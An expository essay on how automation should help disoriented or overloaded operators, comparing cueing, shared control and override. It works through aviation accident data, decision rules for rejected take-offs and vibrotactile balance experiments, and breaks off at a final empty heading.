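# Cueing, Shared Control and Override: How an AI Advisor Should Help an Operator Who Has Lost Track of the Situation

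## Losing track of the situation, and three ways a machine can help

When a pilot, driver or anaesthetist misunderstands what is happening, someone can die within minutes, sometimes seconds. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call an accurate understanding of events situation awareness. Since the 1970s they have also studied how people and computers should divide control of a vehicle, which matters most when the person has lost situation awareness but still holds the controls. A machine can then help in three ways. With cueing, it informs or advises, and only the operator moves the controls. With shared control, operator and machine act on the same control at the same time, and the operator can feel or resist the machine's input. With override, the machine acts without the operator's consent or against their input. Engineers have built all three into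 aircraft and cars, and anyone designing an AI system to advise people in real time must also choose among them.

### Ten seconds in cloud

A pilot is flying alone in a light aircraft, in cloud, with no visible horizon. The aircraft starts rolling to the right at one and a half degrees a second. The semicircular canals of the inner ear, fluid-filled loops that respond to rotation, generally do not detect a roll slower than about two degrees a second. After twenty seconds the aircraft is banked at 30 degrees, but the pilot still feels level.

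The sense of weight doesn't help either. In a balanced turn, gravity and the acceleration of the turn add up to a force that points straight through the cabin floor, as in level flight, and only its size differs. In a turn that holds height at a bank angle φ, the pilot weighs 1/cos φ times as much as usual. At 30 degrees that is about 15 per cent extra, which someone busy with a radio can easily miss. If nobody corrects the bank, it tends to steepen and the nose drops. A pilot who notices the falling altitude and pulls back on the stick mostly tightens the turn, and the result is what pilots call a graveyard spiral.

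Suppose a machine detects the bank now, and in ten seconds the aircraft will be too low and too fast to recover. Those ten seconds are the time budget, which is the time between detecting a hazard and the last moment when recovery is possible.

A recorded voice calling "bank angle" is a status cue, which indicates what is wrong. An arrow meaning "roll left" is a command cue, which indicates what to do. Either way, the pilot has to notice the cue, find the attitude indicator (the instrument that shows the wings against an artificial horizon), believe it, and move the stick. This may take three seconds or all ten.

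Under shared control, a motor pushes the stick to the left. If the pilot's hand is relaxed, the stick moves and the aircraft starts to level almost at once. But a pilot who is sure the wings are already level will hold the stick still against the motor, which delays the correction.

An override rolls the wings level in perhaps three seconds, whatever the pilot does, unless the designers have allowed a veto, a way for the operator to cancel or overpower the machine. The override rescues the aircraft but leaves the pilot's false sensation unchanged or makes it worse. The canals that missed the slow roll to the right do respond to the brisk roll back, so the pilot, now level, feels tilted to the left. Pilots call this "the leans". If the machine returns control at that moment, the pilot may well roll to the right again.

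Writers on automation use "shared control" loosely, as de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) complain in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. They reserve the term for cases where a human and a machine together perform a task that either could, under the right conditions, perform alone. A warning doesn't qualify, because the operator still decides and acts. Neither does a computer that steadies a fighter aircraft too unstable to fly by hand, because the pilot could never do the computer's part. The three authors class automatic emergency braking as traded control, in which human and machine take turns, and on this view an override is traded control that the human never agreed to.

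### Situation awareness and spatial disorientation

The standard account of situation awareness, published by the engineer Mica Endsley in 1995, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. De Winter and colleagues illustrate the levels with a driver passing a parked car. The driver perceives that its front wheel is turned, understands that the car might pull out, and anticipates having to brake.

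Each level can fail separately. A pilot who never looks at the attitude indicator has missed the information. A second pilot sees the altitude dropping but misreads the cause, concluding that the nose is low when the problem is the bank. A third understands the bank but wrongly thinks there is time to finish the radio call first, which is a failure of projection. A voice calling "bank angle" helps the first two pilots, but the third already knows about the bank and needs to know how little time is left.

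Operators can also lose track of the machine's state. A mode error happens when someone acts correctly for one mode of the automation while another is active. These errors are more likely when the automation has many modes and can switch between them on its own.

Spatial disorientation is a false sense of one's own position, attitude or motion relative to the ground or another reference. Researchers disagree over details such as whether the error must start in the senses. Aviation doctors distinguish between unrecognised and recognised disorientation. A pilot who has not recognised the disorientation has no reason to check anything, and a status cue can provide one. A pilot who has recognised it may still be unable to work out which way is up, so a command cue is more useful than a status cue.

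Disorientation differs from other ways of losing track of the situation because the operator's own senses contradict the machine. A distracted driver who hears a collision warning looks up, sees the lorry and brakes. A disoriented pilot in cloud who hears a correct cue to "roll left" feels that doing so would tip the aircraft out of level flight. The basic case for machine help here is that attitude sensors, though they can fail, don't share the inner ear's illusions. But because the correct cue feels wrong, help that depends on the pilot's agreement may fail just when the pilot needs it.

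### Accident figures

*Real-Time AI Assistance for Disorienting Control Tasks* (Mannan, 2026), a doctoral dissertation on guiding disoriented people with AI, attributes 367 fatal accidents between 2003 and 2021 to spatial disorientation. The figure comes from *Spatial Disorientation in Fatal General Aviation Accidents* (2025), by Baumgartner, Sigmon and colleagues, researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They searched the US accident investigators' database for fatal accidents to fixed-wing aircraft in general aviation (roughly all civil flying outside the airlines and charter companies) and counted the reports that mention "spatial disorientation" in the narrative, the findings or the probable cause. Disorientation may not have been the cause in some of these accidents, and the search will have missed cases that an investigator described in other words.

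Those accidents killed 741 people, 11 of them on the ground, and made up 7.4 per cent of the 4,944 fatal accidents in general aviation over the period. Mannan also calls disorientation the leading cause of fatal aircraft accidents, which is hard to reconcile with so small a share.

The most quoted figure is that 94 per cent of general aviation accidents involving disorientation were fatal, against 19 per cent of all general aviation accidents. Baumgartner and colleagues calculated it by repeating their search without the requirement that someone had died, which returned only 390 accidents. The figure overstates a disoriented pilot's risk of dying, because pilots who feel the leans, check their instruments and fly on never enter an accident database. The researchers add that investigators may name disorientation more readily when there is no surviving pilot to interview. Nobody has surveyed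 how often disorientation happens in general aviation.

The trend is worse than the average. Disorientation's share of fatal accidents had fallen from 15.6 per cent in 1970–75 to 9.7 per cent in 1992. Within the new period it rose again, from 4.3 per cent in 2003 to 12.8 per cent in 2021. Part of the rise came from fatal accidents of all kinds becoming rarer, but the yearly table shows that the number of disorientation accidents also rose, from 84 in the first five years to 118 in the last five.

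Of the 367 accidents, 281 happened in weather that requires flying by instruments. In 161 cases the pilot had set out to fly by sight and ended up in such weather, and 127 of those pilots had no instrument qualification. Many had known the forecast. Pilots with under 500 hours of flying had 145 of the accidents, but their risk can't be calculated without knowing how much such pilots fly. Pilots across all the accidents averaged 1,799 hours, so experience is at best a partial protection.

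According to General Aviation News (2026), the FAA issued a notice in January 2026 recommending more disorientation training than its guidelines call for. The notice grew out of the investigation of a 2020 helicopter crash at Calabasas, California. This training aims to help pilots recognise the illusion in time, but it cannot remove the illusion.

### Disoriented, startled, distracted or unconscious

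An aircraft in a steepening bank may have any of four people at the controls, and they can use different help.

A distracted pilot's senses are working, but their attention is elsewhere. A cue is usually enough, and anything stronger is likely to annoy them. A disoriented pilot may hear the same cue and not believe it. For this pilot, a command cue works better than a status cue, having the machine push on the stick may work better than either, and an override is the fallback.

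Startle is an involuntary reaction to a sudden, intense event. The muscles tense, the heart races, and for some seconds the person thinks and acts badly. A startled pilot may pull hard on the stick before knowing why. More information helps little during those seconds, and a loud alarm can itself startle the pilot. It helps more to give one short instruction, or to have a machine hold the aircraft steady until the reaction passes.

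A pilot who has fainted in a hard turn or from lack of oxygen can use neither a cue nor shared control. If a motor pushes on the stick while nobody is holding it, that is effectively an override.

The machine has difficulty telling these people apart because its sensors mostly measure the aircraft. Control inputs give some hints. No input fits distraction or unconsciousness, and steady input in the wrong direction fits disorientation. The pilot's response to a first cue also helps, so a machine with enough time can start with a cue and escalate if nothing changes, but two seconds is too short for that. Mannan sketches a similar system, which would guide a disoriented pilot and take control only in the worst case.

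### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known scale for such choices comes from work on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how an operator on the surface might direct a remote vehicle with a computer's help, and set out ten levels of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated them roughly as follows. The last column applies each level to the pilot in cloud.

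| Level | What the computer does | For the pilot in cloud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The pilot works alone |
| 2 | Offers every option | A list of all possible recoveries |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Two or three recoveries |
| 4 | Suggests one | Command cue: "roll left" |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | The pilot presses a button to accept |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Override after a countdown |
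| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Override with an announcement |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Override with a log to consult |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its program calls for it | Override, usually silent |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the human | Override with no veto |

A status cue doesn't clearly fit any row, because a machine that calls "bank angle" has measured and interpreted a good deal but suggested nothing. Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different extent: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. In a hospital, these could be a monitor that flags a patient's abnormal signs, a program that combines them into a diagnosis, a program that recommends a treatment, and a pump that delivers the drug. Status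 cues belong to the first two stages, command cues reach the third, and an override covers all four. The degree of automation is how much of this chain the machine does. In experiments, a higher degree tends to help while the machine works but hurt once it fails.

Shared control fits neither scheme well. Before the machine can push the stick left, it must sense the situation, interpret it and decide what to do. The pilot is doing the same at the same time and may reach the opposite decision. Both then act on the stick in the final stage, so how far that stage is automated depends on how hard the pilot is gripping.

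Some systems blend the two commands electronically instead of through forces on a stick, for instance by u = (1 − α)h + αm, where h is the human's command, m the machine's, u what the vehicle receives, and α the machine's weight. α shouldn't be read as a level of automation, because its effect depends on how much the two commands differ. If α is one half and the pilot commands ten degrees of right roll while the machine commands ten degrees of left, the blended command is zero, and the aircraft keeps its bank, which neither command called for. When the two commands agree, α has no effect. De Winter and colleagues add that sharing can apply to one control at a time. A driver may share the steering with the car while the car alone keeps the distance to the vehicle ahead, and a single number can't describe that arrangement.

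The ten levels also don't specify timing. Level 6 covers both a two-minute veto window and a two-second one, a large difference for a pilot with ten seconds to act. Mannan recounts a broader objection from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, that a single scale from manual to automatic treats every gain in automation as a loss of human control, when a good design might provide plenty of both. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. They are still useful for describing who has the final say, but they are a poor guide to what happens when a person and a machine both apply force to the same control stick.

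### Trust calibration

Cueing works only if the operator acts on the cue, and shared control works only if the operator doesn't fight it. Both therefore depend on what John Lee and Katrina See, in a 2004 review of trust in automation, called calibration, the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Trust is an attitude, but reliance is the behaviour that matters in a cockpit, so trust calibration here means the match between how much an operator relies on a system and how reliable it is in that situation.

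The match can fail when an operator relies on the system too much, following a bad cue or no longer checking, or too little, ignoring a good cue or switching the system off. Mannan cites research finding that people relied on systems that had already proved unreliable and abandoned sound ones after a single failure.

The words "in that situation" matter because a warning can be more reliable in some conditions than in others. Suppose a bank warning is nearly always right in cloud but also sounds whenever a pilot makes a steep turn on purpose in clear weather. Each of those clear-weather warnings is a nuisance activation, a warning that the operator did not need even though the system worked as designed. A pilot who learns from them to discount the warning by half will trust it too much in clear weather and too little in cloud. Disorientation makes trusting it too little the more likely error,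 because the pilot has to rely on the cue when it feels false and has probably had little practice doing so. An override does not depend on the pilot's trust during the ten seconds, but the pilot has to trust it enough beforehand to have it switched on.

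## Calculating who should act: the rejected take-off

An airliner is accelerating down the runway when an engine-failure warning comes on. The pilot can brake and stay on the ground, or take off on the remaining power and come back to land. The right choice depends mainly on whether the aircraft is below or above V1, a speed that varies with the aircraft's weight, the length of the runway and other conditions. V1 is the highest speed at which the pilot can start to brake and still stop on the runway. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can lose an engine and still reach a height of 35 feet by the end of the runway. The standard procedure is to brake below V1 and take off above it.

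According to Inagaki (2003) in *Adaptive Automation*, pilots have one or two seconds to apply this. In that time they must notice the warning, work out what has happened, decide whether it justifies stopping and, if it does, pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure, and the warning itself may be false.

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a systems engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, had already described the problem in a paper in the conference collection *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1999). According to figures quoted in the paper, pilots reject about one take-off in 3,000, and one rejected take-off in 1,000 ends in an overrun. In 58 per cent of the overruns, the pilot had rejected the take-off above V1. Continuing, or braking correctly, could have prevented 80 per cent of the overruns. These figures cover only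 rejected take-offs, so they can't show how often pilots continued when they should have stopped.

### When the pilot should decide, and when the machine

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a general method for choosing between a person and a machine. It uses each candidate's rates of missed failures and false alarms, the prior probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. For each candidate, the simplest version multiplies the miss rate by the probability of a failure and the cost of a miss, then adds the false-alarm rate multiplied by the probability of no failure and the cost of a false alarm. The candidate with the smaller total should do the job.

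This method scores decisions as right or wrong, but near V1 a right decision can become wrong within a second. Inagaki's model therefore includes delay. In the model, the engine-failure warning can be false, and the pilot takes time to respond and may mistake a true warning for a false one or the reverse. When the pilot can't tell whether the warning is true, a trustful pilot assumes that the engine has failed, and a distrustful one assumes that it is working. The loss from a wrong or late decision depends on the situation. Inagaki compared the expected loss after a warning when a machine decides and when each kind of pilot decides.

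| When the warning comes | Who can start braking by V1 | Who has the lower expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot and machine | Pilot |
| Near V1 | Machine, and a prompt pilot | Depends on the situation |
| Nearer still | Machine only | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1 | Neither | Machine |

Far below V1, a delay by the pilot does little harm, and the pilot may spot a false warning. Almost at V1, the aircraft has to continue, but a pilot who saw the warning come on before V1 may not realise that it is now too late to stop. At that point, the machine has authority only to continue the take-off. Inagaki ruled out letting the machine brake while the pilot is trying to take off, because no pilot would accept that. In every row, a pilot who can't tell whether the warning is true does better to distrust it and go.

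Surprisingly, the machine isn't always the better choice in the third row, even though only it can stop in time. This is probably because a machine fast enough to stop for a real failure can also stop for a false alarm, at high speed and with little runway left. In the journal version of the analysis, Inagaki concluded that neither the pilot nor the machine should always have authority. This is a proof about a model, though, and how far it applies to real cockpits depends on the losses and error rates assumed.

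By the same analysis, a different warning would be better. "Engine failure" is a status cue that means stop just before V1 and go just after it. If the display showed the command "Go" instead, the pilot in the last row would do as well as the machine. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested the idea and found that "Go" and "Abort" messages worked better than an "Engine Failure" caution. But an "Abort" message can go out of date while the pilot is reading it, so they also proposed a display to show how soon the advice would expire. Even with the better messages, participants decided less accurately than was possible when authority could pass between pilot and machine.

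Inagaki, Neville Moray and Makoto Itoh found a similar division of labour outside aviation. Thirty students ran a simulated heating plant whose pipes sometimes leaked or broke. In one mode the computer could only warn and advise, while in the other it could also send a repair crew or shut the plant down without being asked. The students had far more accidents when the computer could only warn. For small leaks, however, they lost less fluid when they made the decisions themselves, especially if the warnings were reliable. The researchers also favoured keeping a person in charge where the main worry was a needless shutdown. Who should act therefore depends on the size of the hazard and the quality of the warning, as well as the time available.

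### A simplified rule

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, apply similar reasoning to a driver who hasn't braked although the car ahead is slowing sharply. A warning prevents the crash only if the computer recognises the danger and the driver's failure to brake, and the driver then responds. They multiply these three probabilities to get the chance that a warning works. Automatic braking needs only the first two steps, so it prevents at least as many crashes. With the same sensors, it is triggered falsely as often as a warning, but false braking can get the car hit from behind, while a false warning is only a nuisance.

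They describe these consequences without adding them up, which the rule below does. This rule is a simplification that starts when an alert occurs and gives each kind of failure one fixed penalty.

- p is the chance that the alert is true.
- C is the loss if a real hazard is not averted.
- F is the loss from acting on a false alert.
- a is the chance that the machine, acting alone, averts a real hazard.
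- r is the chance that the operator, after a cue, averts a real hazard.
- f is the chance that the operator, after a cue, acts on a false alert.

Suppose that an override always acts on the alert and allows no veto. Its expected loss is p(1 − a)C + (1 − p)F. The expected loss from cueing is p(1 − r)C + (1 − p)fF. Subtracting one from the other shows that override has the lower expected loss when

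p(a − r)C > (1 − p)(1 − f)F.

The left side is the benefit from the machine averting hazards that the operator would not have averted, and the right side is the harm from it acting on false alerts that the operator would have ignored.

In an invented case, the alert is usually true but the operator often fails to respond. With p = 0.9, a = 0.98, r = 0.6, C = 100, F = 20 and f = 0.2, the left side is 34.2 and the right side is 1.6, so override is much better. If instead only one alert in five is true and the operator responds well to real hazards (p = 0.2 and r = 0.9), the left side is 1.6 and the right side is 12.8, so cueing is better.

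Most of that reversal comes from the change in p. If p alone drops to 0.2, the sides are 7.6 and 12.8, so cueing is better even with an operator who fails to avert four real hazards in ten. If r alone rises to 0.9, the sides are 7.2 and 1.6, and override is still better.

For shared control, let s be the chance that operator and machine together avert a real hazard, and g the chance that they act on a false alert because the operator gives way. The expected loss is p(1 − s)C + (1 − p)gF. Suppose that half the alerts are true, that s = 0.9 and g = 0.3, and that the other values are those of the operator who often fails to respond. The expected losses are then 22 for cueing, 11 for override and 8 for shared control. Shared control has the lowest loss because it averts most of the real hazards while the operator can still resist most of the false interventions.

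It loses that advantage if the operator resists the true interventions too. Provided that s and g lie between the values for cueing and override, shared control can be the best of the three for some value of p only if

(s − r)/(g − f) > (a − r)/(1 − f).

In other words, shared control must avert more additional hazards for each additional false action than override does. With the numbers above, the left side is 3 and the right side is 0.475. If a disoriented pilot grips the stick so hard that s is only 0.64, the left side falls to 0.4, and either cueing or override is better for any value of p. Inagaki and Sheridan's formula for a steering wheel that stiffens against an unsafe lane change also includes this weakness, since the wheel prevents the crash only if the driver gives way.

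### Why an accurate detector gives mostly false alerts

It is tempting to use the detector's accuracy for p. A detector that catches 99 per cent of hazards sounds as if its alerts should be 99 per cent true, but p also depends on how common the hazard is. If b is the proportion of occasions on which there is a real hazard, h the chance that the detector catches it, and e the chance of an alert when nothing is wrong, Bayes' rule gives

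p = hb / (hb + e(1 − b)).

Raja Parasuraman and Peter Hancock worked this out for collision warnings in cars, in a paper in Scerbo and Mouloua's collection. They imagined a detector that catches 99.23 per cent of impending collisions and gives a false alarm on only 0.5 per cent of safe occasions. Suppose that one occasion in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 occasions, the detector catches about 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and gives about 500 false alarms on the 99,900 safe ones, so only one alert in six is true. If the hazard is ten times rarer, about one alert in 50 is true.

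A simulation based on traffic data from a highway in Albuquerque, New Mexico, gave a more realistic base rate of 173 crashes for every million times that a leading vehicle stopped. At that rate, even if a detector had a 99.99 per cent hit rate and a 0.01 per cent false-alarm rate, about one in three of its alerts would be false.

If p is one in six and the operator averts only 60 per cent of real hazards, the two sides of the rule are 6.3 and 13.3, so the machine should cue the operator and not act itself. The designer can raise p by requiring stronger evidence for an alert, but the detector then misses more hazards. If four alerts in five had to be true when one occasion in 1,000 is dangerous, Parasuraman and Hancock's detector would catch about 93 per cent of hazards instead of 99.

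Another way to raise p is to wait, because the computer can collect more evidence as the hazard gets closer. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting makes a warning less effective, since the driver has less time to respond. An override can come later because the computer reacts faster than the driver. A designer can also combine warning and override, as in the ground-collision system on some fighter aircraft, which warns the pilot first and takes control if the pilot does nothing.

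### How disorientation and lack of time change the answer

To avert a hazard after a cue, a pilot has to accept the cue, choose the right response and finish it within the time budget. If an alert pilot has a 95 per cent chance of accepting the cue and responding correctly, and a 95 per cent chance of then finishing in time, the chance of doing both, r, is about 0.9. With the costs used above, override is then better than cueing only if more than two in three alerts are true.

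A disoriented pilot is less likely to accept the cue, because the correct movement feels wrong. If the chance of acceptance falls to 60 per cent, r falls to 0.57, and override becomes the better choice once 28 per cent of alerts are true. If having less time also means that only half of the pilots who accept the cue finish in time, r is 0.3 and the threshold is 19 per cent. A pilot who disbelieves cues will also ignore more false ones, but even if f fell to zero, the 19 per cent threshold would rise only to 23 per cent.

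The machine also needs time. In the example of the aircraft rolling in cloud, the override took about three seconds to level the wings. With ten seconds available, both pilot and machine may succeed, and with one second, neither will. The case for override is strongest in between, when the machine has time to recover and the pilot probably doesn't. Even then, override may not be justified if a false intervention is dangerous in itself, as it is for an aircraft close to V1.

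### Shared errors, changing habits and responsibility

Cueing has an advantage only if the operator can recognise some of the false alerts. That is difficult when the same fault misleads both operator and machine, as when one bad sensor feeds both the warning and the pilot's display. In the example where only one alert in five is true, raising f from 0.2 to 0.9 makes both sides of the rule 1.6, and the advantage of cueing disappears. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models a person and an automatic monitor whose errors are partly correlated, and finds that the best alert threshold for the monitor alone is not the best for the two together. So r and f have to be measured by testing the operator with that particular machine.

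The rule also treats r as fixed, although people learn from alerts. Parasuraman and Hancock cite research showing that people respond less often and more slowly when most alerts are false. The example in which cueing wins therefore overstates cueing's benefit. An operator who gets four false alerts in every five probably won't keep averting nine real hazards in ten. If r fell to 0.3 and f stayed the same, the sides would be 13.6 and 12.8, narrowly favouring override. Override can change habits too, because a pilot who relies on it may watch the instruments less and get into trouble more often. The rule omits those extra emergencies because it starts at the alert.

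The rule also does not settle who is responsible for a loss. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan observe that if the human must always be in control, a machine may not act on its own judgement, however many crashes it would prevent. They also argue against blaming an operator who had full authority but almost no time to use it. If C and F are equal, the rule treats a death the machine caused as equal to one it failed to prevent. Courts and passengers may see the two differently. Even in Inagaki's driving-simulator experiments, where the computer made no mistakes, drivers accepted automatic braking more readily than having the car block their lane change. A designer can allow for this by raising F, but testing the machine will not show how much to raise it.

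## Vibration cues for people who cannot sense which way is up

The figures above for how often a disoriented pilot follows a correct cue were invented. To learn how well people use such a cue, researchers have to disorient them safely and give them a cue that is always right. The Ashton Graybiel Spatial Orientation Laboratory at Brandeis University does this with a motorised chair called the Multi-Axis Rotation System.

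### Balancing a chair blindfolded

Vimal (2023), in *Could wearable technology keep astronauts from getting disoriented?*, compares the task to balancing a pencil on a fingertip. A blindfolded person is strapped into the chair, which tips left or right like an inverted pendulum, and tries to keep it balanced with a joystick. If θ is the angle from the balance point, the chair accelerates away from balance at 600 sin θ degrees per second squared, up to a limit of 180. Reaching 60 degrees counts as a crash, and the chair slowly returns to its starting position. By this equation, a chair at rest one degree off balance will crash in about a second and a half if nobody moves the joystick.

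People who sit upright learn to do this well. They can sense how far their body is tilted from the pressure on their skin and from the otoliths, small organs in the inner ear that respond to gravity and straight-line acceleration.

The experimenters then tip the chair back by 90 degrees, so the person lies face up and swings left and right like the hand of a clock lying on a table. The chair still swings away from the balance point, because a program simulates the pendulum. But gravity now pulls towards the person's back at every angle, so the person cannot use it to sense the angle.

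The semicircular canals still respond to rotation, but the brain has to add up every movement since the start to work out a position from their signals. The errors accumulate, so people lose track of their position within seconds. They keep correcting, but around a point that drifts away from the true one. In the laboratory's earlier experiments, 90 per cent of participants felt disoriented in this position and all of them drifted. As a group they barely improved with practice, probably because only a crash showed them where they were.

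### Vibrators on the arms

In 2023 Vimal, Alexander Panic, James Lackner and Paul DiZio published a test of whether vibration could replace the missing sense of position. They attached four small vibrators along each of the participant's arms, from shoulder to wrist. When the chair tipped left, the left arm vibrated, starting near the shoulder at 1 degree and spreading towards the wrist at 7, 15 and 31 degrees. No vibration meant the chair was balanced.

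Thirty people took part, ten in each of three groups. All balanced upright on the first day and lying back on the second, for 20 trials a day. The "cue only" group had the vibrators on both days and did ordinary balancing on the first. The "cue and training" group had the vibrators and a training programme on the first day. The "training only" group did the same programme without vibrators.

The training moved the balance point 5 to 30 degrees away from upright. The experimenters told people where it was for the first four trials. For the next eight, they hid it and started the chair at a random angle. Sitting upright made the chair fall, so people had to stop lining themselves up with gravity. Those with vibrators could find the balance point by searching for the angle where the vibration stopped.

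The table gives the standard deviation of the chair's angle in degrees, so lower numbers mean steadier balancing. Nobody had a cue in the last four trials.

| Group | Day 1, upright, last two trials | Day 2, lying back, trials 1–4 | Day 2, trials 13–16 | Day 2, trials 17–20, no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 9.1 | 22.3 | 20.4 | 20.3 |
| Cue only | 7.2 | 16.8 | 14.8 | 19.3 |
| Cue and training | 4.7 | 11.6 | 8.0 | 15.0 |

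The vibration clearly helped. When people first lay back, the training-only group crashed 2.5 times as often as the cue-only group. But the cue-only group learned very little after that. Its crash rate fell by a barely significant amount statistically, and nothing else improved. The cue-and-training group crashed less and also became steadier and slower. By trials 13–16, its crash rate was about a twenty-fifth of the training-only group's, though it was still less steady than it had been upright.

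It is harder to say how much the training contributed. The cue-and-training group was already the steadiest on the first day, and when participants first lay back, every group's spread rose to between 2.3 and 2.5 times its upright value. In those first trials, the two groups with vibrators differed reliably only in the size of their joystick movements. The better evidence for the training is that only the cue-and-training group later reduced its spread significantly.

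With the vibrators off, neither group did significantly worse than people who had never had them, and the researchers concluded that the cue had not created a harmful dependence. Both groups' averages were slightly better than the training-only group's, but ten people per group is too few to rule out a small harm. The cue-and-training group's spread nearly doubled without the vibrators, so much of what it had learned was how to use them.

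### Trust or skill?

After the first trials lying back, 90 per cent of the people with vibrators reported that the vibration contradicted their own sense of where they were. On a ten-point scale of confusion about their position, the two groups with vibrators rose from under 2 when upright to nearly 7 when lying back, and the training-only group reached nearly 8. Yet the people with vibrators still trusted the device to indicate the balance point correctly. Their average trust rating was 84 per cent in the cue-only group and 92 per cent in the cue-and-training group, with no significant fall when they lay back.

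Vimal suggests that this stated, "cognitive" trust may differ from gut-level trust, and that stated trust does not ensure that people will rely on the device. The second point is well supported, since the cue-only group trusted the device and knew that they were disoriented, yet improved little. But the researchers did not measure gut-level trust. They inferred from how badly people balanced that it was missing.

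Lack of skill would explain the same results. Someone may fully trust a buzz on the left forearm and still be too slow to work out how far to push the joystick to the right, in a chair that can crash in a second and a half. The vibration also gave only the chair's angle, although participants reported that their sense of motion had weakened too. They said it conveyed none of the urgency of being about to crash. The cue-only group rarely acted against the cue outright. In its first trials lying back, it pushed an already falling chair further off balance only about 0.4 per cent of the time. That measure doesn't detect hesitation, so it can't settle whether the problem was distrust or lack of skill. A slower task, with time to work out what each vibration meant, would help separate the two.

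### Martian and lunar gravity

In *The effect of vibrotactile feedback on performance, perception and trust when balancing*, Vimal, DiZio and Lackner (2025) tipped the chair only part of the way back, which left a weak gravity cue. The fraction of gravity acting in the plane of balancing is the cosine of the tilt angle, so 68.7 degrees imitates Mars (0.38) and 80.5 degrees imitates the Moon (0.166). Thirteen people with vibrators and thirteen without practised upright, then did three trials each in the Earth, Martian, lunar and zero-gravity positions, in random order.

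Both groups performed worse as gravity weakened, but the group with vibrators declined less. From curves fitted to the four positions, the researchers estimated that vibration reduced the average distance from the balance point when gravity was below 0.82 of Earth's, and reduced crashes only when it was below 0.1. Vibration did little to delay the decline, since average distance became reliably worse than each group's own Earth level at about 0.45, with or without vibrators. It also did not make people less confused about their position or speed at any level of gravity. Trust stayed between 80 and 85 per cent throughout.

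In a second experiment, thirteen new people used the vibrators for 16 lunar trials in a row. They started badly, but by the end their crashes, distance from balance and spread had returned to Earth levels without any special training. Their confusion about speed also went away, but they still drifted slightly more than on Earth and were just as confused about their position. Vimal and colleagues suggest that vibration may have strengthened the weak signal from the otoliths. Because this experiment had no group without vibrators, some or all of the improvement may have come from practice alone.

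Vibration has also helped people after spaceflight had really disturbed their sense of balance. In *Vibrotactile Feedback Improves Manual Control of Tilt After Spaceflight*, Clément, Reschke and Wood (2018) tested astronauts just after short missions. The astronauts wore vibrators around the torso that came on when the body tilted too far.

### Vests in helicopters

US Navy and Army researchers have tried a similar cue in real aircraft. Their Tactile Situation Awareness System is a garment with vibrators around the torso. *Tactile Situation Awareness System Flight Demonstration Final Report* (McGrath, Estrada and colleagues, 2004) describes ten flights with it in a Black Hawk helicopter in September 1997.

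This version signalled drift while the helicopter hovered. If the helicopter drifted left, the left side of the vest vibrated. It pulsed once a second for a drift of 0.3 to 0.7 metres a second, four times a second up to 2 metres a second, and ten times a second above that. The pilots wore glasses that blurred the view outside but left the instruments clear, and a safety pilot flew with them.

Three pilots, one of whom flew the test twice, made simulated take-offs and landings on a ship, first with the vest on and then with it off. They rated their own situation awareness from 1 (very good) to 5 (very poor), giving scores between 1.5 and 2 with the vest and 4 or 5 without it. These ratings are weak evidence for the size of the benefit, because the pilots knew when the vest was on and the project was meant to demonstrate the technology to its sponsor.

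The U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory reports that in a later simulator test, in 2010, ten pilots hovered in dust that thickened until it hid 99 per cent of the view. After a minute, they had drifted more than three times as far without the vest as with it.

The helicopter pilots called the vest intuitive, and one said, "I didn't have to think," but the people in the chair felt a conflict. One likely reason is that a slow drift produces no sensation. *Spatial disorientation and countermeasure training for next-generation aircraft* (Kim and Kirollos, 2026) explains that the inner ear can't detect steady motion in a straight line. The vest therefore signaled motion the pilots couldn't feel, while the vibrators in the chair often contradicted a false feeling. A pilot with the leans also has a false feeling, so the hover results may overstate how much a vest would help in that case.

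Researchers proposed such garments in 1989. Kim and Kirollos reviewed 118 sources and concluded that touch and sound cues were promising but not yet commonly used by pilots.

### Roll commands in airliners

Airliners rely on speech and symbols. According to the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* (2021), above 130 feet a recorded voice calls "bank angle" when the bank exceeds 35, 40 or 45 degrees. The call does not repeat for the same angle until the bank returns to 30 degrees or less. This status cue gives no direction, and the manual lists no visual alert to go with it.

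The same aircraft also has a command cue for recovery, a red arrow on the pilot's display and a voice calling "roll right" or "roll left."

The *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual* shows the arrow alongside a bank pointer that has turned solid red. Flaps 2 Approach's *Roll Command Alerting System (RCAS)*, a guide for flight-simulator hobbyists, gives the trigger as 45 degrees.

A cue that gives a direction is useful because a disoriented pilot can look at the attitude indicator and still roll the wrong way. Kim and Kirollos describe how a pilot with the leans may mistake the aircraft symbol for the horizon symbol. They cite surveys of four air forces in which 23 to 37 per cent of respondents had experienced a roll-reversal error.

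The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of US government and industry, recommended roll guidance after studying 18 accidents and incidents in which crews had lost track of what the aircraft was doing. Its *Safety Enhancement SE 205.4* (2018) estimates that fitting the guidance to about 2,000 older airliners, 19 per cent of the fleet, would have cut the risk of such events by 3.9 per cent in 2025. If every airliner carries the same risk, that equals preventing about one event in five on the aircraft fitted with it. The team closed the proposal in 2018, when manufacturers reported that it was not feasible for models no longer in production.

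### Channel, direction and practice

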